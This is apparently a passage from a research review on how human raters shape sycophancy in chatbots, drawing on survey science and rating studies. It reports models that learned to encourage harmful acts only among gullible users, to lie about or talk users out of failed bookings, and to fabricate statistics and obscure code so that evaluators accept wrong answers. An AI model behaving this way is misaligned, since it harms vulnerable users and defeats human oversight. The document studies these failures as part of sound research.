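These ratings don't show what the same users would have thought of a less agreeable answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to validating or critical advice in three experiments. The 2,405 participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English.

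In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either backed the poster or agreed with the Reddit readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the difference validation made on scales from 1 to 7.

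| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also placed more trust in the validating adviser's competence and integrity. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read validation.

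Participants rated validating advice higher, but not overwhelmingly so. The published confidence interval for the live chat implies that their quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that is right, a random participant who got validation would give the advice a higher rating than a random participant who got criticism roughly 59% of the time. The share might be quite different if the same people chose between the two answers side by side, since they would see what the validating answer had left out.

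The live chat is also harder to interpret than the imagined disputes. According to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts. They instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have rated the second chatbot lower just because it criticized them unfairly. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often read neutrality as approval.

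Cheng and colleagues looked for kinds of people who were unaffected by validation. Gender, agreeableness and use of AI were related to some of the ratings, but no trait they measured significantly changed how much validation raised liking or trust. However, the advice changed people's minds more if they had a favourable attitude to AI in one experiment, and if they thought the adviser was objective in another. Participants rated advice more highly if they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same advice labelled as AI. Choosing raters by demographic group would probably not have removed the preference for validation, though a sample of 800 can miss modest differences between groups.

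Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped having conversations with chatbots because of it but kept using them for practical tasks. If such people also stop rating personal advice, a larger share of those ratings will come from people who enjoy flattery.

### A few easily swayed users

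A weakness can do damage even when few users share it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. In one version of this setting, 98% of users rewarded sound advice and 2% rewarded encouragement to go ahead. Background notes hinted that the 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

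After training, the model encouraged the 2% and kept giving the rest sensible advice, even when the notes didn't call the 2% gullible. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But where the chatbot had to report a failed booking, it stopped lying about the failure and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

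In the mixed pools described earlier, training pushed towards agreement only when at least a quarter of the raters were deferential. That threshold existed because the same score applied to every user. When users rate their own conversations, the prompt can reveal who is asking, and the reward can differ between kinds of user.

Suppose a base model endorses a harmful plan in 10% of replies, and the reward gap is +2 for 2% of users and −2 for everyone else. With $\beta = 2$, a model that can tell the groups apart will endorse the plan in 86% of replies to the first group and 0.2% of replies to the second. The overall rate falls from 10% to 1.9%, so a developer who watched only the average would see a large improvement. If the model can't tell the groups apart and learns from their pooled choices, it endorses the plan in about 0.3% of replies to either group.

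Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, partly because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and so can only learn tricks that work on the whole pool. They note an exception for raters who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, because the conversation reveals something about them.

The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and built the vulnerability into the simulation. Later reports suggest that a small vulnerable group exists. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure is evidence that training had taught the model to single these people out.

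### When the rater shares the mistake

Users may also reward agreement because they believe what they wrote. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled rating, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than rating by other people.

Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 25% of the time. Nearly every user who sends a message stating the belief holds it, so these users choose the endorsement 80% of the time. If 30% of independent raters share the belief, they choose it 41.5% of the time. The reward gap would be +1.39 with the users' ratings and −0.34 with the independent ones, so training would push the model toward endorsement in the first case and away from it in the second. But if 90% of independent raters share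 the belief, they choose the endorsement 74.5% of the time, and switching to independent raters achieves little. The conjecture therefore predicts that the switch helps most with uncommon false beliefs.

The benefit of independent raters would be small if raters favour agreement out of kindness to whoever is asking, because independent raters can be kind too. Existing data can't separate this motive from a liking for being agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found a contrast between Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers, but both groups wrote their own prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, validation raised quality ratings at least as much among people who imagined a dispute as among people discussing their own. But the researchers had asked those imagining a dispute to put themselves in the user's place, which independent raters needn't do.

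A direct test could begin with a quiz to find people who hold one of about 40 harmless, checkable misconceptions. Some days later, half of them would each write a chatbot a message about the topic. The researchers would show everyone who wrote about the same misconception the same pairs of answers, one endorsing it and one correcting it, with equal length and warmth. If each message had its own pairs, each pair would get only one author's vote, which isn't enough to estimate its log-odds.

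The other half, who hold the same misconceptions but wrote nothing, would judge those pairs as replies to a stranger's message. Before the rating, the researchers would give each person a randomly chosen factsheet on either the misconception or an unrelated topic. The table shows how often each group would pick the reply that endorses the misconception if a single motive drove every choice.

| Raters | Motive: shares the mistake | Motive: kindness to whoever asks | Motive: dislikes being corrected |
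|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who still hold the belief | Often | Often | Often |
| Authors who have read the facts | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Strangers who still hold the belief | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Strangers who have read the facts | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

With about 400 independent choices in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. They would need more choices in practice, because each person would judge several pairs.

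The conjecture also concerns the finished chatbot. Testing that part requires a second stage, because a difference between the raters might shrink or grow in training. The researchers would collect tens of thousands of comparisons from authors and, on the same pairs, from members of the public who had not seen a factsheet. They would train one reward model on each set of comparisons and then one chatbot with each reward model, keeping everything else equal. They would then compare how often the two chatbots endorsed false beliefs.

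### What only users know

Whatever that experiment found, hired raters would still have to guess what users want. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5, the less validating model, felt like the loss of a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a personality. Independent raters can't report a user's wish for agreement or for brevity, though whether those wishes should count in the same way is a separate question.

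Defenders of user ratings can also propose collecting them some time after the answer is given. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, says that short-horizon evaluations reward answers that echo users' beliefs or encourage risky actions. Someone who was told that a poor business plan was brilliant might rate the answer well that day but badly a year later.

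Delaying the rating helps only if events reveal the mistake. Flu usually passes by itself, so a week later the woman with the antibiotics may well credit the tablets and the chatbot that approved them. A quarrel may not expose bad advice either, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise after being validated.

Much also depends on what the developer measures. Han and colleagues found that new users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The flattering GPT-4o update also did well on daily return. A company that measures long-term satisfaction by return visits could therefore end up rewarding the same answers as before. It also has a commercial reason to choose that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo to OpenAI's staff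 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Delayed ratings would be more useful if users judged the advice again after learning the facts. In the proposed experiment, the authors who read the factsheet would do this within minutes, and their choices would show how much of users' preference for agreement remains after they learn they were wrong.

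## What survey research shows about inattentive and agreeable respondents

Pollsters dealt with unreliable answers long before AI companies did. Some respondents agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out. Others choose the first answer that seems good enough, or give an opinion on something they have never thought about. Raters probably have similar habits, but a preference comparison differs from a survey question, so these habits may take another form or disappear.

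### Agreeing with any statement

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defined acquiescence as the tendency to "endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

One question can't separate belief from acquiescence, because a respondent who agrees that antibiotics cure flu may believe it or may agree with everything. Researchers therefore show a random half of respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 10% of people agree with anything, and 5% of the rest hold some false belief. When the statement expresses the belief, 14.5% agree with it. When the statement denies the belief, only 4.5% disagree. The 10-point gap equals the share of people who agree with anything. A pollster who used only the first wording would overestimate the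 belief by a factor of nearly three.

Hill and Roberts ran this test on 53 questions in the United States and China for *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025). For all but one question, the original wording gave the higher estimate of how many people held the belief. The gap reached 43 points among Chinese respondents on the claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. These gaps appeared even though Hill and Roberts had excluded people who failed attention checks, and paying for correct answers didn't solve the problem.

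They suggest taking the midpoint of the two estimates. This works if acquiescence inflates one as much as it deflates the other, but they acknowledge they haven't tested that assumption. In the invented example, the midpoint is 9.5%, still almost double the true figure.

Researchers disagree about why people acquiesce. Some treat it as a personality trait, and others as deference to an interviewer of higher status. People may also say "yes" because they don't know the answer and it is the easiest reply. A deferential rater might side with the user, or with the company that wrote the guidelines, no matter how much time she had, but a rater who says "yes" because she doesn't know the answer might stop if she could look it up.

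For decades, studies usually found that less educated people acquiesce more. Hill and Roberts initially reported the same pattern, but their data included 14 respondents whose education level a survey company had recorded as −3105. Without those 14, acquiescence rose with education. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) found the error and, in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the experiment on the original survey platform and on a panel with more reliable members. On the original platform, the average gap between the two wordings was 11.7 points, and it again grew with education. On the more reliable panel, the gap was 4.9 points and had no link with education.

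Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents produced the surprising pattern, and suspect that some had invented their postgraduate degrees. A developer who recruits nurses online without checking their credentials could get similar respondents. Acquiescence also seems to vary between pools, since the same questions produced a gap more than twice as large on one platform as on the other.

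### Settling for a good enough answer

Acquiescence may be partly a way of saving effort. Under Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing, people are more likely to settle for an adequate answer when the question is hard, when they are less able to answer it and when they care less about answering well. These conditions can compound one another, and *Satisficing*, an early paper on the idea, describes ability and motivation as interacting with the burden a survey imposes.

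Mild satisficers still think about the question but stop early or consider only one side, while severe satisficers pick an answer that looks reasonable without thinking about the question. Either may choose the first acceptable option, agree with the statement, give every item the same score or answer "don't know".

Raters have plenty of reason to satisfice on the flu comparison. They have to read two answers and know, or find out, what antibiotics do, and they may earn the same whichever answer they choose. A hurried rater who picks the answer with the friendlier opening line is satisficing mildly, and one who picks without reading is doing so severely.

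### Answering without an opinion

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined a panel of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one year were only weakly related to their answers in another. He argued that many respondents had no real opinion and chose more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such a response a non-attitude.

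Non-attitudes are easy to miss in aggregate results. If half of a group hold firm views and the other half choose at random between two options, 75% of the group will repeat their earlier answer when asked again. That looks like moderately stable opinion across the whole group, even though half the answers contain no information.

People who give unstable answers may still have an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to raters and describe a later account by the political scientist Zaller. He proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater might choose the comforting answer when she thinks of the user's fever, but choose the correction when she thinks of antibiotic resistance. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference and accept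 that training on it can be defensible. A rater who picks the correction in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, but a single click doesn't show whether she has that preference or chose at random.

### What carries over to comparing answers

Classic acquiescence can't occur in a preference comparison, because neither button means "agree". The nearest equivalent is siding with the claim in the user's message. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that match the user's views, but their analysis doesn't show whether raters were siding with the user or already shared the user's belief.

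Researchers could adapt the pollsters' reversed statements to test whether raters side with the user. They would write one message from a user who believes that antibiotics cure flu and another from a user who believes they don't. A separate group of raters for each message would then choose between the same two answers, one supporting each view. Suppose 60% pick the accurate answer when the user is wrong and 80% pick it when the user is right. The 20-point gap measures how far raters side with the user. Raters who themselves believe that antibiotics cure flu would choose the inaccurate answer either way, which would lower both figures without changing the gap.

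Leniency is another possible counterpart. If a rater is equally generous to both flu answers, that generosity has no effect on a reward model, which learns only from the difference between them. Leniency matters more when users give a thumbs up to a single answer, or when different people score the two answers. Switching from comparisons to scores can also change which answer wins. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher score.

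Shortcuts based on order, length or tone would affect training differently. A rater who takes the first acceptable answer favours whichever one she reads first, so if the software shuffles the order, her choices are effectively random. Shuffling doesn't help with a rater who judges by length or confidence, and she could favour either the sycophantic answer or the accurate one. A correction that explains the difference between viruses and bacteria may be longer than a cheerful endorsement of the user's mistake, but the endorsement may sound more confident.

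| Survey habit | Possible counterpart in rating | Evidence that it favours agreement | Likely effect on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the statement | Siding with the user's claim | Measured as a lean in preference data, with the motive unknown | Moves it towards agreement |
| Agreeing with the statement | Scoring every answer leniently | Supposed | None if one rater judges both answers |
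| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing by order | Supposed | Shrinks it if the order is random |
| Considering only part of the question | Choosing by length or confident tone | Supposed | Depends on which answer is longer or surer |
| Answering without an opinion | Choosing at random | Inconsistency measured, but not on agreeing and correcting answers | Shrinks it |

### Raters who contradict themselves

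Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a scale of roughly 100 points. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. For the median rater, the share was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

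The PRISM figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The researchers matched the prompts but not the replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply. Someone who scores two different replies differently may think one is better. In a wider search of PRISM, 54.9% of nearly 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. Participants scored up to four replies to a message, so many of those pairs probably compare different replies to the same message.

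The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a person rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once. One person typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another read the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) twice and scored it 89, then 15. Someone scored a reply that merely repeated the user's question 47 one time and 1 the other.

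Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four other cases to confusion or careless reading, and the last to a real but unsettled view.

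These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they had already reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about such exchanges. PRISM's participants also scored replies alongside others, so the same greeting might have received 10 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a worse one. Because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, the 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are.

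*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two annotators unknowingly label 80 items twice, making subjective judgements such as whether the writing was annoying. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other for 67. People can be fairly consistent even on questions of taste, although two annotators can't represent a whole workforce.

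In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed people's judgements. They used three pairs of prompts, each pair being what they considered the same request in different words. A person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers concede that any difference in wording might matter to somebody, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

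### Are inconsistent raters also more lenient?

If unstable ratings scattered evenly around the right answer, a developer could average them out by collecting more. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't. For this test they couldn't rely on repeated ratings, so they grouped PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within one theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of her scores}}$$

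A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random from everything she rated. Most raters had ratios below 1. Those with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). The more consistent half of raters gave prompts harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. The researchers conclude that unstable raters are systematically more permissive.

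However, the ratio may not measure stability, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who scores a mild question about child safety 10 and a request for grooming tactics 95 has a higher ratio than someone who scores every prompt about children 90. Part of the correlation may therefore come from strict raters who treat a whole subject as harmful. Separating this from instability would require a test with repeated prompts.

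The researchers also tested the effect of having only a few people judge each prompt, by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Their main result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. They don't explain how they calculated the percentage from the counts. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. They also report no comparison with halves chosen at random, which would show how many close verdicts change with any change of raters.

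The PluriHarms analysis found that race, gender, age, education, income, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to screen raters in advance, though the analysis covered 97 people, too few to exclude small effects. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, so rewriting the questions on difficult themes might help more than replacing the raters.

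Both datasets bear only indirectly on sycophancy. A rater who scores harm leniently may or may not be lenient towards a user's medical mistake. If she is, and her judgements are also unstable, a developer who treats her ratings as harmless noise will underestimate how much they bias the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

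### How the task changes the answers

The layout of a task can change both the labels and the model that learns from them. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task of marking tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When both questions were on one screen, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language, they marked 33.5%. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the five versions.

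Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each version. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The single-screen models had no such disadvantage with hate speech. The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice.

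The order of the questions also matters. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. A rating form that asked about warmth before accuracy might similarly change which flu answer people prefer overall. This is a guess, because people in both experiments labeled tweets rather than compared answers.

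Clearer instructions can improve accuracy more than extra pay. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people label images under precise rules, incomplete rules or vague standards, and offered some of them a £3 accuracy bonus on top of their £4.50 pay. People with precise rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards, while the bonus improved accuracy by 3%. The group with both precise rules and the bonus was about 87% accurate, but took 32% longer per image than the fastest group.

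For the flu comparison, a vague standard would be "choose the more helpful answer". A more specific rule might require the rater to reject any answer that endorses a false medical claim before considering tone. This would leave less room for satisficing, because she could no longer decide on tone alone and think she had done the job, though she would still need to recognise the false claim.

### Fatigue and strain

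Even a well-designed task gets harder to do carefully after many repetitions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined this in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Runs of identical labels grew from an average length of about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last batches. The increase in long runs came mostly from two of the annotators and occurred in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is consistent with annotators paying less attention as they went on, though three people are too few to show how common the problem is.

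Kern and colleagues also suspected fatigue. Models predicted offensive-language labels less well when people assigned them in a second pass through the tweets rather than the first. But there was no similar drop for hate-speech labels, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

A rater's standards can also drift between sessions without any sign of tiredness. In the study of writing style, one annotator called 5.6% of a group of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on another day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. If a rater's tolerance for flattery shifted like this, a developer who collected all the corrections for one topic on Monday and all those for another on Friday could mistake a change in the rater for a difference between topics.

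Strain might affect which answers raters prefer as well as how closely they pay attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained stress will favour answers that validate the user immediately and delay any advice. The strain might come from distressing material in the comparisons, or from content moderation if a vendor assigns raters to both. Most published evidence of psychological strain concerns moderators, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers.

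They also calculate how shared working conditions could make a large pool less informative. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The pool then provides only as much information as

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured it directly among preference raters. If it were that high, though, a developer who counted heads would be far too confident in the pool's average.

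### What quality checks miss

Attention checks catch people who don't read the question, but people who pass them can still give poor answers. On Cruz and colleagues' original platform, the suspicious link between education and acquiescence weakened but didn't disappear among respondents who passed every check. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent ratings persisted among people who passed attention checks. They recommend repeating some items without telling raters, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

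A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict may pass the attention checks and look consistent, but the dataset then records the chatbot's preferences, including any tendency to agree that it learned in training. The chatbot's biases may also differ from a person's. Braun tested five language models on legal texts and found that, in English, they answered "no" more often when a neutral choice was rephrased as a yes-or-no question. Most did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the claim. These were survey-style questions, so the result doesn't show which flu answer a chatbot would choose, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot reproduces human acquiescence.

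Developers may bring back the "agree" option that an ordinary preference comparison lacks if they show annotators a language model's suggested label and ask them to review it. Kern and colleagues expect more projects to do this, and they warn that annotators may rely on the suggestion instead of judging for themselves. A satisficing rater has a reason to accept the suggestion, since agreeing takes less thought than disagreeing.

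Repeated items can't show how a rater interprets the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and that both can apply their own meaning consistently. A rater who thinks a good assistant backs people up would choose the response endorsing the leftover antibiotics every time she saw the pair, so she would rank among the most reliable people in the pool on every test of attention and consistency.

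## Whether knowledge and time lead raters to prefer true answers

A nurse is worth her higher fee as a rater only if knowing about antibiotics makes her more likely to choose the answer that corrects the user's mistake. She has to notice that the other answer is false and mark it down for that, however warm or confident it sounds. The same is true of a freelance writer given ten minutes and a search engine. Most of the relevant experiments test whether people notice errors, and few test which answer they then choose.

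### Corrections against persuasive errors

Sharma and colleagues tested human raters on the same 266 misconceptions they had used to test Claude 2's reward model. These range from the belief that vaccines are dangerous to the belief that all cells have a nucleus. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it. Five crowdworkers then picked the better reply to a user who had stated the misconception. The workers had passed two rounds of screening, but they got almost no instructions and were told not to look anything up.

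Across 1,330 choices, the workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that non-expert feedback alone might not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

These workers were judging replies to someone else, so they can't have made mistakes because they liked being agreed with. But the arguments they read were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told the model to make them subtle and deceptive. A casual endorsement of taking leftover antibiotics would probably fool fewer people. The researchers also concede that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which a well-informed rater might defend.

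The researchers also plotted how often each worker chose the correction. If a few unreliable workers made most of the mistakes, a developer could fix much of the problem by choosing raters better. But workers' scores would differ by chance even if they were all equally reliable. Someone who picks the correction 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 items. The plot also compares accuracy only with the number of choices each worker made, so it can't show whether the more accurate workers knew more.

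Ordinary users prefer more accurate answers, but mainly when the difference in accuracy is large. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how accuracy affects users' choices between answers that are alike in other respects. A typical user picks an answer with a perfect accuracy score over one scoring 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, but picks an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases and almost never picks an answer that scored 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 57% corresponds to a lead of 0.28. In Bai and colleagues' data, a single feature such as matching the user's views could add 0.24, so a preference for agreement that strong would nearly cancel the perfect answer's advantage. The comparison is rough, because the datasets differ and an AI judge supplied the accuracy scores. A second judge often disagreed with it about answers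 in the middle of the scale, and scoring errors can make users look less sensitive to accuracy than they are.

### Wording that hides mistakes

Confident wording makes false statements harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to check the answers for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google, then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

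| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers got the order of accuracy backwards. They thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found errors in those answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones. Few of the workers were clicking through without reading, since in a similar task they marked down replies that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers for checking a whole list of possible faults, which gave them little reason to look up each claim. The researchers had no special knowledge of the subjects either, so the gap between the two columns probably reflects how carefully each group checked more than what it knew.

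A separate group of workers scored the answers' overall quality. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, and more assertive answers tended to score higher, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. A correction of the flu message that opens with "it's hard to be certain" could therefore score lower than a confidently worded false answer.

Training can then teach a model to exploit what its evaluators miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming task had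 10, all engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements by people with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
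| Programming | Two simple tests, to imitate human checking | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any more answers right after training. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, the models misled people far less.

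The first row gives reason to doubt that more time will solve the problem. The people whose judgements trained that reward model were under no time pressure, yet the finished model improved just as much at passing off wrong answers as correct. The final evaluators still had only three minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have caught without time pressure. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and no user in their tasks held a false belief that the model could endorse.

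An invented example connects these findings to sycophancy. Suppose raters who notice the error in the endorsement of leftover antibiotics choose that answer 10% of the time. If everyone else chooses at random, the endorsement never wins more than half the votes, even if few raters notice the error. But if its confident tone leads the others to choose it 70% of the time, it wins if fewer than a third of raters notice. If training makes it so persuasive that the others choose it 90% of the time, at least half the raters must notice to keep it from winning. So a pool of raters that knows enough to reject sycophantic answers early in training may not know enough to reject them later.

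### Experts and lay people judging the same answers

Most direct comparisons of experts and lay people come from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade the accuracy of 150 answers that GPT-3, an early language model, gave to patients' questions. About 100 members of the public then judged a selection of these answers, mixed with doctors' replies, without knowing which were which. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, only 8 points more than the 87% for low-accuracy ones. They called 81% of the doctors' replies valid. The low-accuracy group includes answers that physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than wrong.

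Two smaller studies found something similar. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The lay ratings were favourable throughout, differed little between the chatbots, and were inconsistently related to the physicians' ratings. Lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians thought them more accurate, but found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, experts rated one group of answers clearly less accurate than the others (3.7 against 4.3), while ten patients considered every answer trustworthy.

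*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) is a counterexample. Five people with a medical background and five without rated simplified answers about diabetes almost equally trustworthy, at 4.00 and 4.02 out of 5 respectively. The system that wrote the answers used retrieved sources, so the answers may have contained few mistakes for the better-informed group to catch.

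People can also pick the better answer without spotting everything wrong with the worse one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines with a chatbot's. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Yet all three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. A preference dataset records only which answer the rater chose, so on these questions the beginner's ratings would have been about as useful as the expert's. The flu comparison may be harder, because two equally well-written replies can differ in only one claim.

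Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, come closest to comparing how well experts and lay people recognise sycophancy. They took Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply in its usual voice, as a friend and as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people marked whether each reply agreed with the poster's explanation of events, agreed with the poster's moral judgement of others, or heightened the emotion.

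The majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of such endorsement that both clinicians marked (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. False alarms were less common than misses, since lay raters correctly cleared 86% of the cases in which both clinicians saw no endorsement. Lay people rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, although AI judges found that the friend endorsed posters' views more often.

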